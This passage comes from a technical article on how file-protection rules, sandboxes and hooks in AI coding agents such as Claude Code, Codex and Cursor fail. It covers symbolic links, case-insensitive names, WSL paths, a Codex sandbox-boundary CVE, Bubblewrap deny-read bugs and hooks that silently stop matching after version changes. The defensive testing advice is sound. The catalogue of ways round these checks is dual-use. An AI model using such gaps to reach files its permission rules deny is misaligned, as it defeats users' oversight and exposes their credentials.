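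This matters to Dana if any of her users has a home folder that is a symbolic link. Suppose `/home/lee` on a Linux machine points to `/data/home/lee`. The rule `~/.ssh/**` refers to files under `/home/lee`, but an error message may show the `/data/home/lee` path instead. An agent that copies the path from the message then requests the same keys under a path that the older matching code didn't connect with the rule.

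A better test would check that the guardrail treats a protected file the same way under every name. The link can be in the request, the rule or both, and it can be the file itself or a folder above it. The agent can read, edit, search or use a shell command. A computer can run all 24 combinations in seconds, so the hard part is thinking of them.

Deletion needs its own tests, because a deletion that follows a link destroys files outside the folder being deleted. On Windows, a junction is a kind of link between folders. According to the July 2026 release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*, the Claude Code harness had deleted files outside a worktree (an extra working copy of a repository) during its own cleanup, when it removed a worktree that contained a junction or a link to a folder. The hook author yurukusa, in *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, also lists a user's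 report that a shell deletion had followed junctions into the whole profile folder.

### Upper and lower case

Windows and most Macs treat `.ssh` and `.SSH` as the same name when they look up a file, while Linux normally treats them as two names. A checker that distinguishes them is therefore correct on Linux, but on Windows and most Macs its rule for `.ssh` misses the same path written as `.SSH`.

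Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had this defect in the code that protects its sensitive configuration files, such as `.cursor/mcp.json`. According to MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, versions up to 1.6.23 checked the file names case-sensitively, so on a case-insensitive disk a name with different capitalisation reached the same file without triggering the protection. NIST (2025) published its entry on the defect on 3 October. Version 1.7 fixed it by ignoring case in the comparison, according to the security company SentinelOne.

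MITRE describes the defect as something an attacker could exploit, but an agent could also trigger it by accident, just by capitalizing a path inconsistently. The defect can also pass internal tests as correct behaviour. Many teams run their automated tests on Linux servers, where `.Cursor` and `.cursor` are different folders, so a test that expected the rule to treat them differently would pass. It isn't public whether Cursor's team tested this way.

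Ignoring case everywhere is a reasonable fix for a list of protected files, since the worst result on Linux is that the guard blocks a harmless file whose name differs only in case. It is riskier for allow rules, because a Linux user who has allowed edits to `build` may have a separate `Build` folder that they never meant to include.

### Drive letters, network paths and two systems on one machine

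Claude Code converts Windows paths before matching them, so `C:\Users\omar` becomes `/c/Users/omar`. According to Anthropic, an absolute rule for that drive must therefore begin with `//c/`, and a rule that begins with `//**/` covers every drive. yurukusa reports in *Claude Code ignores my permission rules and prompts anyway* that rules written with backslashes, as Windows displays paths, never match the converted form. Needless prompts would alert Omar to this mistake in an allow rule, but he might never notice it in a deny rule.

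A network path names a file on another computer, as in `\\server\share\file`. If Omar also connects that share to the drive letter `Z:`, the file has both a local name and a network name. Even looking up a network path may cause Windows to send the user's credentials to the computer named in the path. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.292, neither an allow rule nor a hook can approve a read from a network path in advance. The user normally gets a prompt, unless permission prompts are turned off altogether. For shares that people use every day, Anthropic recommends assigning a drive letter and adding that drive to the session.

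Omar has two home folders under WSL. The Windows one is `C:\Users\omar`, which Linux programs normally see as `/mnt/c/Users/omar`, and the Linux one is `/home/omar`. Each may hold its own SSH keys. When he runs the agent inside WSL, Dana's rule `~/.ssh/**` covers the Linux keys but not the Windows keys, which the agent can also reach. The Windows keys need an extra rule, `Edit(//mnt/c/Users/omar/.ssh/**)`. If the agent ran on Windows itself, the rule for that folder would need the `//c/` form.

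Administrators can use the `wslInheritsWindowsSettings` setting to make Claude Code inside WSL follow the rules they wrote for Windows. In WSL, a rule that begins with `//c/` would refer to a top-level folder called `/c`, which doesn't normally exist there. The rule protects nothing in WSL unless Claude Code translates it, and an administrator who tested it only on Windows would have no reason to suspect this.

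### Resolving both paths before comparing them

The usual repair is to work out which file each name refers to and compare those. A careful checker does the following.

1. It replaces `~` and any variables with the values that the program opening the file will use.
2. It joins a relative path to that program's working directory.
3. It follows links from left to right, and climbs a level for `..` only when it reaches it. If `shop/keys` links to `/Users/dana/.ssh`, then `shop/keys/..` is `/Users/dana`. Tidying up the text first would give `shop`, which is wrong.
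4. It resolves the fixed part of the path in the rule in the same way.
5. It compares the results folder by folder. Comparing only the opening letters would make `/Users/dana/.ssh-notes` look like part of `/Users/dana/.ssh`.

Teaching slides from UT Austin give a short example in Python. The agent is allowed to use a folder called `/repo` and asks for `exports/latest`, which looks like a file in that folder but is a link to `/private/payroll`. The code follows the link and blocks the request because the target is outside `/repo`.

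Claude Code checks both the requested path and the resolved path. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. This seems right, because Claude Code then takes the more cautious option when only one path matches. For deny rules whose own path goes through a linked folder, Anthropic describes matching at the real location only for macOS and Linux, so it's worth testing such rules on Windows.

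A file that doesn't exist yet has no real location to look up. The UT Austin code rejects any path that isn't an existing file, which suits a tool that only reads files but would stop an agent from creating them. A common solution is to resolve the nearest existing folder and add the new name to the end. This still misses links that point to a missing file, because writing to such a link creates the file at the link's target. Claude Code's editing tools avoid this by refusing to write to any path that is itself a link and directing the model to the target.

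A link can also change after the guard checks the path but before the file is opened. Build programs routinely change links, for example by pointing one called `latest` to each new version. The gap is usually a few milliseconds, but if the guard prompts the user, it lasts until the user responds, which can take much longer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools check again when opening a file that the path still leads to the approved location, and they refuse paths they can't resolve, such as links that form a loop. The harness can't do the same for a shell command, because another program opens the files.

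Hard links are a rarer problem. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and neither name points to the other, so resolving one path doesn't reveal the other. A checker can detect that both paths lead to the same file by comparing the identification numbers the file system assigns, but it needs the protected file's number for the comparison.

A path rule can miss a protected file when the request doesn't contain the file's path. A search through a whole folder can read the file without naming it, and a Python script can open files that its command line doesn't mention. Claude Code applies its file rules to shell commands that it recognises, and Anthropic has extended that coverage over time. In August 2025, the developer Freitag found that a command for comparing two files could display one that a rule had denied. When he tried again in version 2.0.22, Claude Code asked for permission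 first. In November 2026, Anthropic changed the checks on the copy and move commands, `cp` and `mv`, so that they also apply when the model writes the command with its full path, as in `/bin/cp`.

For such cases the operating system's sandbox is the better tool. Another approach is to list where the agent may work instead of what it mustn't touch. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a setting that blocks the built-in editing tools from every path outside the working directories, in every permission mode. Dana's users would then depend on the agent having the right working directory instead of on her having thought of every name for `.ssh`. The working directory can also be a source of error, and a defect in Codex once put the sandbox's boundary in the wrong place.

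## How can a sandbox end up protecting the wrong directory?

The harness determines which folder the user wants the agent to stay in and passes it to the operating system when it starts a command in the sandbox. The operating system has no other information about what the user wants, so if the folder is wrong, it enforces the wrong limit just as strictly.

Harnesses usually build the sandbox around a working directory, but one session can involve several. The user starts the agent in one folder, the model may ask to run a command in another, and a hook may start in a third. On the developer's own machine, all three are often the project folder, so code that picks the wrong one still works.

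### The Codex defect of September 2025

When the model in Codex generates a shell command, it can specify the folder to run it in. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that folder as the sandbox's writable area. They should have used the folder where the user started the session.

Suppose Dana had started one of those versions in `/Users/dana/shop`.

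| Folder in the model's request | Folder that should be writable | Folder the defect could make writable | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop` | `shop` | `shop` | None |
| `shop/api` | `shop` | `shop/api` | Blocks harmless writes in the rest of the project |
| `/Users/dana/blog` | `shop` | `/Users/dana/blog` | Exposes another project |
| `/Users/dana` | `shop` | `/Users/dana` | Exposes the home folder, including the SSH keys |

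A model could make any of these requests while working on a legitimate task. If Dana mentions that her blog links to the shop, the model may well run a command in `blog`. A working sandbox would block any write there, and Codex could then ask her for permission.

In the message accompanying the fix, Bolin (2025, *codex-linux-sandbox*) attributes the problem to the two functions that started sandboxed commands, one for macOS and one for Linux. Each accepted a single working directory and used it both to run the command and to set the sandbox boundary. The fix gave each function a separate value for each purpose. According to NVD, version 0.39.0 also resolves the boundary to its real location and checks that it comes from the folder where the user started the session.

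GitHub rated the defect 8.6 out of 10 (high), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) scores it 8 on an older version of the scale. Neither NVD nor GitLab mentions anyone losing files because of it. The sandbox's block on network access still worked, presumably because it is an on-off setting that doesn't depend on any folder. A confined command could therefore have overwritten Dana's keys but not sent them anywhere.

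Users could easily have missed how important the update was. NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.39.0* lists the repair among 14 changes, under the title "ensure cwd for conversation and sandbox are separate concerns" (`cwd` is the current working directory). The only new feature at the top of the notes is a command for reviewing code.

### Why a test that stays in the project folder passes

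If a test starts the session in `shop` and runs every command there, the right folder and the wrong folder are the same, so the defective code and the repaired code behave identically. Adding more tests of this kind doesn't help, because the faulty lines run every time and give the correct answer.

The old functions made the gap harder to see because they accepted only one folder. A test that called one of them directly couldn't reproduce the failing case, which needed two. Bolin added the second value along with a test named `sandbox_distinguishes_command_and_policy_cwds`.

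A test for this defect needs a session folder and a command folder, neither inside the other. It should run a command in the command folder that tries to write to both. The write to the session folder should succeed, and the write to the command folder should fail. The test should check both results, because a sandbox that blocked every write would pass a test that checked only for the failure.

Temporary folders can make such a test misleading. Automated tests tend to create their projects there, but Codex and Claude Code normally let sandboxed commands write to a temporary folder regardless of where the session started. If the test's "outside" folder is one of these writable folders, the write succeeds even when the boundary is correct.

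OpenAI's staff may have run into the defect without recognising it. In the table's second row, the sandbox blocks a legitimate write. That looks like a sandbox that is slightly too strict, and a busy programmer would probably approve the command. GitLab credits the discovery to someone outside OpenAI, Tzanko Matev of Codetracer.

### A data type for absolute paths

Codex is written mainly in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that supplies a value of the wrong type. Codex's developers later introduced a type called `AbsolutePathBuf`, which can hold only an absolute path, and began using it for the sandbox's writable folders in December 2025.

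The reason for extending it appears in *fix: use AbsolutePathBuf for permission profile file roots*, a change that covered the folders in Codex's permission profiles. A relative path such as `./output` could reach Codex by three routes, and the correct reading depended on the route:

- In the settings of a skill (a folder of instructions and files for a particular task), it is relative to the skill's folder.
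- In a model's request to run a command, it can be relative to that command's working directory.
- In a message from another program that controls Codex, it has no agreed starting point, so the sender should supply an absolute path.

The old type accepted all three and left later code to work out the starting point. Codex now converts the path when it reads the settings or the request, while the right folder is still available, and rejects relative paths from other programs. On 8 April, pakrym-oai (2026) extended the new type to the working directories of commands and sandbox requests in *codex-linux-sandbox*.

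This rules out the error where the program passes a relative path deep into its code and some function interprets it from whatever folder is current. It would not have prevented the September defect, because `/Users/dana` is a valid absolute path and the old code would have accepted it as the boundary. The type also doesn't guarantee that a path exists or that the program has followed its links. To catch the September mistake, the compiler would need separate types for the session's folder and the command's, so that it could reject code that mixed them up.

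Codex has taken a while to separate the working directory from the project root. On 24 April 2026, Bolin removed the need to supply a working directory when converting old sandbox settings, because it had forced code to "invent" one (*codex-linux-sandbox*, 2026). Three days later, he removed the symbol `:cwd` from permission profiles, because they also had `:project_roots` and having both made it ambiguous which folder a permission started from. In his note on that change (*codex-linux-sandbox*, 2026), he added that Codex still used the active working directory as its single project root and that a later change should separate them. A developer changing this code in April could therefore still have confused the two, though this isn't evidence that the old defect had returned.

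The boundary can now also move during a session. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a `/cd` command that lets a user change folders without restarting. Codex checks the new folder against the session's permission profile before it rebuilds the sandbox. It also drops instruction files that applied only to the old folder and loads those for the new one. A test that checks the boundary only at the start of a session would miss errors in any of these steps. Anthropic took a simpler approach in November 2026 for sessions that a user controls from another device, and stopped that device from moving the session to another folder.

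### Denied files that the Linux sandbox left readable

A sandbox can have the right outer boundary and still fail to apply the exceptions inside it. Claude Code combines the paths in its sandbox settings with those in the user's permission rules, so a rule that denies reading `.env` should also stop a shell command from reading that file. On Linux, Claude Code uses Bubblewrap, a program that runs a command with a restricted view of the file system and can hide a file by placing `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty, over it.

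This works for a specific path such as `./.env`, but a rule such as `Read(./.env.*)` contains a wildcard, and no file is literally called `.env.*`. In *A Deny Read Bug in Claude Code's Bubblewrap Sandbox*, impactaky found that Claude Code did not handle these patterns correctly when it set up Bubblewrap, and shell commands could sometimes read files that the user had denied. Version 2.1.40 fixed the bug.

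Anthropic's own documentation used `./.env.*` and `./secrets/**` as example patterns, so careful users were likely to have copied them. Testing the rule through the built-in Read tool would have been falsely reassuring, because Claude Code enforces that tool's rules itself, without Bubblewrap. Testing shell commands on a Mac would have used Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into macOS, instead of Bubblewrap.

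Codex has to solve the same problem. viyatb-oai (2026), in *codex-linux-sandbox*, describes a different method for each operating system:

| System | What Codex does with a denied pattern such as `**/*.env` |
|---|---|
| macOS | Gives Seatbelt a rule containing the pattern |
| Linux | Searches for matching files before the command starts and hides each one, including the targets of links |
| Windows | Refuses to run a command in the sandbox if it can't enforce the denial |

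If the search on Linux fails, Codex doesn't run the command, though it has a built-in substitute if the usual search program isn't installed. A successful search finds only the files that exist at that moment, so it presumably misses a matching file that appears while the command is running. Users can also limit how many levels of folders Codex searches, which saves time in a large project but could leave deeper files readable. The same configuration line may therefore protect slightly different files on a Mac and on Linux.

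Another Claude Code defect involved a file that didn't exist yet. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725*, the Bubblewrap sandbox in versions before 2.1.2 failed to protect a project's `.claude/settings.json` if the file was missing at startup. The folder around it was writable, so a command in the sandbox could create the file. A test on a project that already had a settings file would have passed. When a protected path is missing, Codex places `/dev/null` where the first missing file or folder would go, so that nothing can create it.

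Missing folders can also make a sandbox too strict. Omar might share one Codex configuration between Windows and WSL that lists a writable folder found on only one of them. *Commit graph* (2026), a log of changes to Codex, records that Codex used to treat such a missing folder as a fatal error under Bubblewrap. Since March 2026, it has skipped the folder and continued. This seems safe, because leaving out a writable folder only reduces where Codex can write.

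### Hooks that start in the wrong folder

A hook depends on a working directory before it examines a request, because the harness has to find the script. Suppose Dana registers her guard as `./hooks/guard.sh`. The shell finds the script when it runs from `shop`, but when it runs from `shop/api` it looks for `shop/api/hooks/guard.sh`, which doesn't exist.

An absolute path fixes this on Dana's Mac, but it fails for everyone else if she puts it in the project's shared settings. To avoid this, one installer that sets up hooks for several coding agents keeps relative paths in a project's shared settings, because its developers assume those hooks run from the top of the repository. It writes absolute paths into a user's personal settings, since the agent may start those hooks from any folder.

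That assumption doesn't hold for every agent, or even for every hook in one agent. According to a reply in *Stop hook uses wrong (or different) working directory when executing*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a plugin's "stop" hook, which runs when the agent finishes, starts in the project folder. The plugin's other hooks start in the folder where the plugin is installed. Cursor did this on purpose so that plugins written for Claude Code could find their files, though the reply concedes that it is surprising. A developer who tests one hook therefore can't assume that the others start in the same folder.

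Relative paths can also fail when people keep one `.cursor` configuration folder and link to it from several projects. In *Cursor Hooks Relative Path Fails When Using Symlinked .cursor Directory*, Cursor replies that it resolves `./hooks/format.sh` from the working directory, usually the project folder, and not from the real location of `.cursor`. So Cursor doesn't look in the folder that holds both the script and the configuration that names it.

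The working directory can also be wrong before the agent receives it. In *Remote-WSL broke my AI agent hooks with one malformed cwd*, UB3DQY describes running Codex through the VS Code editor on Windows, with the project open in WSL. The project was in `E:\work\my-project`, which Linux programs should have seen as `/mnt/e/work/my-project`. Codex instead received a path that began with VS Code's installation folder and ended with `e:\work\my-project`. Codex still answered a simple prompt, but it marked the hooks as failed.

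UB3DQY checked the settings, the shell and the Python installation, then ran the hook command by hand. It worked because the manual test started in a valid folder, which removed the cause of the failure. The bad path appeared only in Codex's internal log. Starting Codex from a WSL terminal in the project folder avoided the problem. These hooks only saved session notes, but a guard started the same way would have inherited the same bad directory.

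### Are sandboxes still better than rules?

A sandbox mostly works for shell commands because it doesn't have to predict which files a command will touch. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also points out that programs started by a command, such as Git, package managers and test runners, inherit the sandbox's limits. Willison (2026), in *30th May 2026*, quotes Anthropic's aim of setting "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", regardless of why the agent tries to go further.

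Sandboxes are also easier to test in one respect, because the harness passes the sandbox a fairly short list of folders, and a test can try one write inside each and one outside. But one wrong entry affects every command, whereas a missing text rule may affect only one way of writing a path.

Small mismatches tend to be less dangerous with a sandbox than with a deny rule. Some programs don't work in a sandbox, so Claude Code has a list of commands to run outside it, which it matches against the command's text. If someone lists `docker *` and the agent writes `/usr/local/bin/docker`, the text doesn't match. According to Anthropic, the command then stays in the sandbox, where it may fail, but the user's files stay protected. The same mismatch in a deny rule would let the command through. A command that does match the list runs with the user's full access, so a broad entry gives up much of the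 sandbox's protection.

A sandbox is a different piece of software on each platform, while a text rule can run the same code everywhere, even if the paths differ. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2, but has no sandbox on native Windows, and Bubblewrap doesn't work on WSL1. On Ubuntu 24.04, the default security policy blocks a feature that Bubblewrap needs, so Claude Code and Codex users may have to install an extra profile. OpenAI says Ubuntu 25.04 shouldn't need one. The two agents also behave differently when a sandbox component is missing.

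Codex now has its own sandbox for Windows because the built-in options didn't suit it. OpenAI rejected AppContainer, which confines a single application, because an agent has to run shells, build tools and whatever else a project needs. It also rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, because the agent has to work with the user's actual files and tools. A successful test on a Mac is therefore weak evidence of what Codex's Windows sandboxing code does on Omar's machine.

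A default sandbox may also protect less than people expect. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described a default that limited writes to the working directory but allowed reads from nearly the whole computer. A shell command could have read Dana's keys but not changed them. Denying those reads takes a separate setting, `denyRead`, or a `Read` rule that Claude Code passes to the sandbox.

Dana still needs permission rules for the built-in file tools, but Claude Code reads paths in those rules differently from paths in the sandbox settings. An absolute path starts with one slash in the sandbox settings and two in a permission rule. In the sandbox settings, `.` means the project folder if it is in the project's settings file, and `~/.claude` if it is in the user's own. Anthropic's example is a configuration that blocks reads from the home folder but allows them from `.`. It works as intended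 in the project's settings, but in the user's own settings it makes the project unreadable. Dana would notice that mistake within minutes, but she would take much longer to notice a `denyRead` entry that pointed to the wrong folder, because all her commands would still work.

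## What breaks when the guardrail and the agent are on different versions?

An agent update can also break Dana's hook, even if all its paths are correct and nobody has touched the script. She tested it against one release of Claude Code, which Anthropic updates several times a week. Anthropic's changelog has entries for seven dates between 30 October and 10 November 2026, and at least four of those entries include changes to how hooks behave. Some of Dana's users will have a newer release than hers, some an older one, and a few will run the hook in a different agent.

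### What the harness and the hook have to agree on

*The Agent Hook Convergence* (Vaughan, 2026) compares five coding agents that arrived at much the same design for hooks without a common standard, but differ in the details. The harness and the hook have to agree on the name of the event that triggers the hook, the name of the tool it applies to, the fields in the request and the format of the reply. The examples in the table come from Vaughan, Anthropic, Cursor's *Third Party Hooks* and GitHub, which makes the Copilot agent.

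| Part of the agreement | In Claude Code | In another agent | If the hook uses the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event name | `PreToolUse` | `BeforeTool` in Gemini CLI | The hook never starts |
| Tool name | `Bash` | `Shell` in Cursor | The hook never starts |
| Field in the request | `tool_name` | `toolName` in one of Copilot's two formats | The hook runs but finds nothing to check |
| Field in the reply | `permissionDecision` | `permission` in Cursor's own format | The harness may ignore the decision |

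The agent's developer can change any of these in an update, and Dana has no say in it. Some developers try to keep old hooks working. For example, Claude Code labels one permission mode Manual but still sends it to hooks as `default`, so that scripts that look for `default` keep working.

### A renamed field, line by line

Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a short script that stops the agent from editing `.env`, `package-lock.json` or anything in a `.git` folder. Claude Code runs it before each call to the Edit and Write tools. The script reads the file's path from the `file_path` field.

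Suppose a future release renamed that field to `path`, though nothing in Anthropic's documentation suggests such a plan. The table shows how the script handles an edit to `/Users/dana/shop/.env`.

| Step in the script | With today's format | After the hypothetical rename |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The request contains `file_path` | The request contains `path` |
| Extract `file_path`, or use an empty string if it's missing | `/Users/dana/shop/.env` | An empty string |
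| Look for `.env` in the result | Found, so the script blocks the edit and stops | Not found |
| Look for `package-lock.json` and `.git/` | Not needed | Not found |
| Finish | Already finished | The script raises no objection |

A deny rule for `.env` would still stop the edit after the rename. Without that rule, the agent might make the edit without asking if the user had chosen to accept edits automatically.

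The empty string comes from `// empty` in the script, which makes the JSON reader `jq` output nothing when a field is missing. Removing it wouldn't help, because `jq` would then print `null`, which doesn't contain any of the protected names either. The fault is that the script finishes the same way whether the file is harmless or the path is missing.

A unit test wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic suggests testing a faulty hook by feeding it a sample request, but a sample written before the rename would still contain `file_path`, so the test would keep passing.

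The fix is to block the edit if the extracted path is empty and show a message explaining why. This is safe here because every Edit or Write call must name a file. In a hook that covered all tools, the same check would block calls that have no path. The check also wouldn't help if Anthropic renamed the Edit tool, because Claude Code would no longer run the script for edits.

Hooks for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, have failed in this way. A guide that agents use when writing these hooks gave the wrong names for the request's fields, according to a correction made in February 2026. Hooks written from the guide read an empty tool name and failed silently. In another case, a hook program recognised three names for the shell tool, but VS Code sent a fourth, `run_in_terminal`, so the program returned nothing for every command. VS Code logged each run as a success. A guard that missed the same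 name would have let all those commands through.

### An old agent with a new configuration

A new hook may depend on something an older agent doesn't have. Anthropic gives minimum versions for many features, and ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes* list the release that added the working directory to the hook's input.

| What the hook relies on | First version | On an older version |
|---|---|---|
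| The working directory, `cwd`, in the request | 1.0.54 | The request doesn't show which folder `../cache` starts from |
| `if`, which limits a hook to certain calls | 2.1.85 | Claude Code ignores it and runs the hook on every call to the chosen tool |
| `Edit,Write` as a way of naming two tools | 2.1.191 | Claude Code presumably finds no tool of that name, so the hook never starts |
| `onFailure: "block"`, which blocks the action if the hook fails | 2.1.295 | The setting presumably has no effect, and the action proceeds |
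| `Bash` hooks that also cover commands started with the Monitor tool | 2.1.314 | The hook doesn't check those commands |

Some of these mismatches are more dangerous than others. Suppose Dana writes a hook that denies every call it receives and uses `if` to send it only deletions. On version 2.1.84, the hook would block every shell command, and users would complain the same morning. But `onFailure` matters only when the hook fails, so a user on version 2.1.294 could work for months without the protection and discover it was missing only when the script crashed.

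Some hook replies also require a minimum agent version. For example, a hook may replace a risky command instead of denying it, changing a permanent deletion into a move to the trash. NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.24* (2026) lists support for such replacements in Copilot's command-line agent as new on 10 April. An earlier version would presumably have run the original deletion, even though the hook had worked correctly.

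### A new agent with an old hook

A bug fix in Claude Code 2.1.195 is the clearest documented example of an update that could switch off a hook. It concerned the matcher, the line of configuration that selects which tools trigger a hook. Agents can get extra tools from MCP servers, which are programs that use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code puts the server's name in each tool's name, so all tools from a search server called `brave-search` have names that start with `mcp__brave-search__`.

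Before the fix, the matcher `mcp__brave-search` caught all of these tools, because Claude Code accepted a match on part of a name if the matcher contained a hyphen. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195* describes this behaviour as accidental. Claude Code now compares the whole name, so the same matcher catches none of the server's tools. To catch them all again, the user has to change it to `mcp__brave-search__.*`.

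Anthropic had good reason to make the change, since partial matching could also run a hook on the wrong tool. But the update disabled the guard for anyone who relied on partial matching, while the guard's own tests still passed. Tool names can also change without an update. If a user installs the same server as part of a plugin, Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the name of each tool, and a matcher written for the shorter name stops working.

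Another change affected plugin hooks, which until version 2.1.207 could insert a user's settings into their shell commands with the placeholder `${user_config.*}`. Claude Code now reports an error instead of running a shell command that contains this placeholder. When a hook has an error, the action normally proceeds, so a guard that this update broke may protect nothing until its author rewrites the command.

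A new tool can create a gap in a guardrail's coverage even if every existing tool keeps its name. The Monitor tool gave the model another way to start shell commands, and hooks registered for `Bash` didn't cover it until version 2.1.314. Someone who wrote a hook before Monitor existed couldn't have allowed for it. Anthropic's fix changed what `Bash` covers, so people with old hooks don't have to edit them.

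Tool names probably change as well. Anthropic's documentation from 2025 lists `Task` as the tool for starting a subagent, a helper that works on part of a job. GitHub's current table of Claude tool names lists it as `Agent`, with `Task` also accepted, while Cursor's table lists only `Task`. This looks like a rename that other companies have adopted at different speeds. A hook that checks for both names is safer than one that checks for only one.

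GitHub has made two changes to Copilot that could surprise people with old hooks. First, according to GitHub, Copilot's command-line agent no longer reads hooks from `~/.copilot/config.json`. A guard in that file still looks installed, but it doesn't run until the user moves it to a supported place, such as `settings.json` in the same folder. Second, an older copy of GitHub's reference says a failed hook never blocks the agent, but the current one says that if a command hook crashes before a tool call, the call is denied. That is better for guardrails, but a hook that used to crash without consequence would now block every call it covers.

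### One hook in two products

Cursor loads hooks written for Claude Code by default, so Dana's guard can run in an agent she has never tested, for a user who never chose to install it there. Cursor translates most event and tool names and accepts replies in Claude Code's format, but some features have no equivalent. For example, a hook for the `PermissionRequest` event doesn't run in Cursor.

Tool names are easy to mix up. The sample configuration for Claude Code in Cursor's documentation uses the matcher `Shell`, which is Cursor's name for the tool that Claude Code calls `Bash`. A hook copied from this sample into Claude Code wouldn't run on shell commands.

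The import itself can also fail. In *Claude hooks don't work*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a Mac user reports that Cursor never loaded the hooks in `.claude/settings.json`, although it immediately loaded an identical hook from its own file. Another thread, *Gaps in claude-code SessionStart support*, concerns hooks that give the agent extra information at the start of a session, which Claude Code reads from `additionalContext` and Cursor reads from `additional_context`. The user who found the difference now sends both fields. Losing this information isn't dangerous, but the same mismatch in a field that carries a denial could disable a guard.

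In *Two days tracing a silent deny*, the developer lezli01 describes a failure from August 2026. On a Windows computer, Cursor's command-line agent reported that it had finished its work and exited normally, but it hadn't changed any files. Cursor had imported two Claude Code hooks, written their commands for PowerShell and then run them in bash, a different shell. Bash stopped with a syntax error, and its error code happened to be the one that means "block this action", so Cursor blocked every file edit and shell command.

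The cause was an environment variable called `MSYSTEM`, which Git Bash sets in every program it starts. lezli01 ran the same agent with the same hooks several times, a few minutes apart. The agent created its test file when the variable was absent, but when it was set, Cursor blocked five attempts and no file appeared. A developer who started Cursor from an ordinary Windows terminal would not have seen the bug. Cursor's staff reproduced it on the day of the report but gave no date for a fix.

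Copilot's command-line agent also reads hooks from a project's `.claude/settings.json`, where the capitalisation of an event name can change the field names those hooks receive. The request contains `toolName` and `toolArgs` if the event is written as `preToolUse`, but `tool_name` and `tool_input`, as in Claude Code, if it is written as `PreToolUse`. Someone who changed the capitalisation for consistency could leave a script reading fields that the request no longer contains.

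Anthropic's file-protection script uses the second spelling, so Copilot would run it and send it a `tool_input`. But the script needs a `file_path` in that input, and GitHub doesn't specify what `tool_input` contains, so the hypothetical rename could be a real problem for anyone who opens the same project in Copilot. The only way to find out is to test the script there with a harmless edit.

Microsoft's earlier preview page, *Agent hooks in Visual Studio Code (Preview)*, stated that VS Code used the same hook format as Claude Code and Copilot, but the current guide, *Configure agent hooks in Visual Studio Code*, warns that "sharing a hook file location does not establish runtime compatibility". VS Code still has an older harness, called Local, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. According to the *Legacy Local hooks reference*, Local accepts Claude Code's hook configuration but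 ignores the matchers, so a hook meant only for edits runs on every tool call.

### Pinning the agent, and what it costs

Pinning means staying on a version that somebody has tested with the guard. Since version 2.1.163, Claude Code has let administrators set the oldest and newest versions people may use, with `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion`. An upper limit prevents surprises from running a new agent with an old hook. A lower limit prevents the problems in the table of minimum versions, but it presumably can't block releases before 2.1.163, which don't recognise the setting.

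The drawback of an upper limit is that it delays repairs to the guardrails themselves. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) records that version 2.1.163 also fixed deny rules for paths starting with `~/`, which had failed when a command used `$HOME` instead. The same version fixed a defect in which Claude Code sometimes didn't apply an organisation's permission rules at all. It came out on 4 June, one day after 2.1.162. A company that had settled on 2.1.162 to protect its hooks would have kept both defects.

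Automatic updates avoid this delay. When Anthropic fixed its deny rules for symbolic links a second time, users on automatic updates received the fix automatically, according to GitLab, while those who updated by hand had to install it themselves. At Anthropic's early November pace, a company that froze its version for a month would miss about 17 dated sets of changes.

Pinning the agent's version may not keep its behaviour the same. Claude Code normally fetches feature flags, which let a developer turn functions on or off without a new release. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching them. A company that wants to keep the behaviour it tested may need this setting as well as a pinned version.

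Setting a minimum agent version takes little effort, and most teams whose guard needs a recent feature should probably do it. Setting a maximum makes sense for a few days while somebody tries the guard on the new release. A longer freeze is harder to justify, because it keeps known defects in place to avoid incompatibilities that may never occur.

### Version numbers and strict scripts

The fields that Claude Code sends with every event don't include a version number, so a hook can't use one to recognize a request format its author had never seen and stop. The hook could run `claude --version` instead, but that shows the installed release, and a session that began before an update may still be running the old one.

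A version number helps only if the developer raises it for every change that matters and the program on the other side checks it. Copilot's hook files have a version number, but it describes the configuration file, not the requests that the hook receives. It stayed at 1 when Copilot switched from allowing an action after a hook crash to blocking it. VS Code's Local harness accepts a version number in the file but sends the same requests regardless.

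Checking the version number can also backfire. If a Copilot hook file has a version number that Copilot doesn't accept, Copilot rejects the whole file. That is reasonable for a file it may misread, but it discards every guard in the file, and the agent presumably keeps running without them.

Dana's most practical fix is to make the script reject requests it can't interpret. Microsoft's sample hook does this by stopping with an error if the request has no `toolName`. In current versions of Copilot, that error blocks the tool call. In Claude Code, Dana's script would have to exit with code 2, because most other error codes let the action proceed.

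The script should require the fields it uses and ignore the rest. Claude Code added a field for the session's temporary folder in version 2.1.257, and a script that rejected unfamiliar fields would have started blocking harmless work with that release. Checking for missing fields is worthwhile even in a ten-line script, because a mismatch between 20 fields and 21 led to CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024.

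A strict script interrupts people when a format changes. If Anthropic renamed `file_path`, Dana's repaired guard would block every edit until she updated it. That is still better than letting every edit through, because her users would report the problem within hours and she could fix it by changing one word. Similarly, a program that records agent sessions rejected requests from VS Code because some fields had different names and the time was in a different format, and users saw warnings. Its developers then made it accept both formats and added tests for each.

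Strictness doesn't help if a field keeps its name but changes its meaning. If `file_path` began to hold a path relative to the working directory, the script would still find a value and continue. Its three patterns would mostly still work, but a rule that searched for `/Users/dana/.ssh/` would not.

It also doesn't help if the name of a tool changes, because the harness never starts the script. Dana can reduce this risk by leaving out the matcher, so the hook runs before nearly every tool call, and having the script prompt the user about any tool it doesn't recognise. Her users would get an extra prompt whenever Anthropic added a tool, and each call would take slightly longer. But if the name of the event changed, the script wouldn't run at all, so no check inside it could report the problem.

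## Why does nobody notice when a guardrail stops working?

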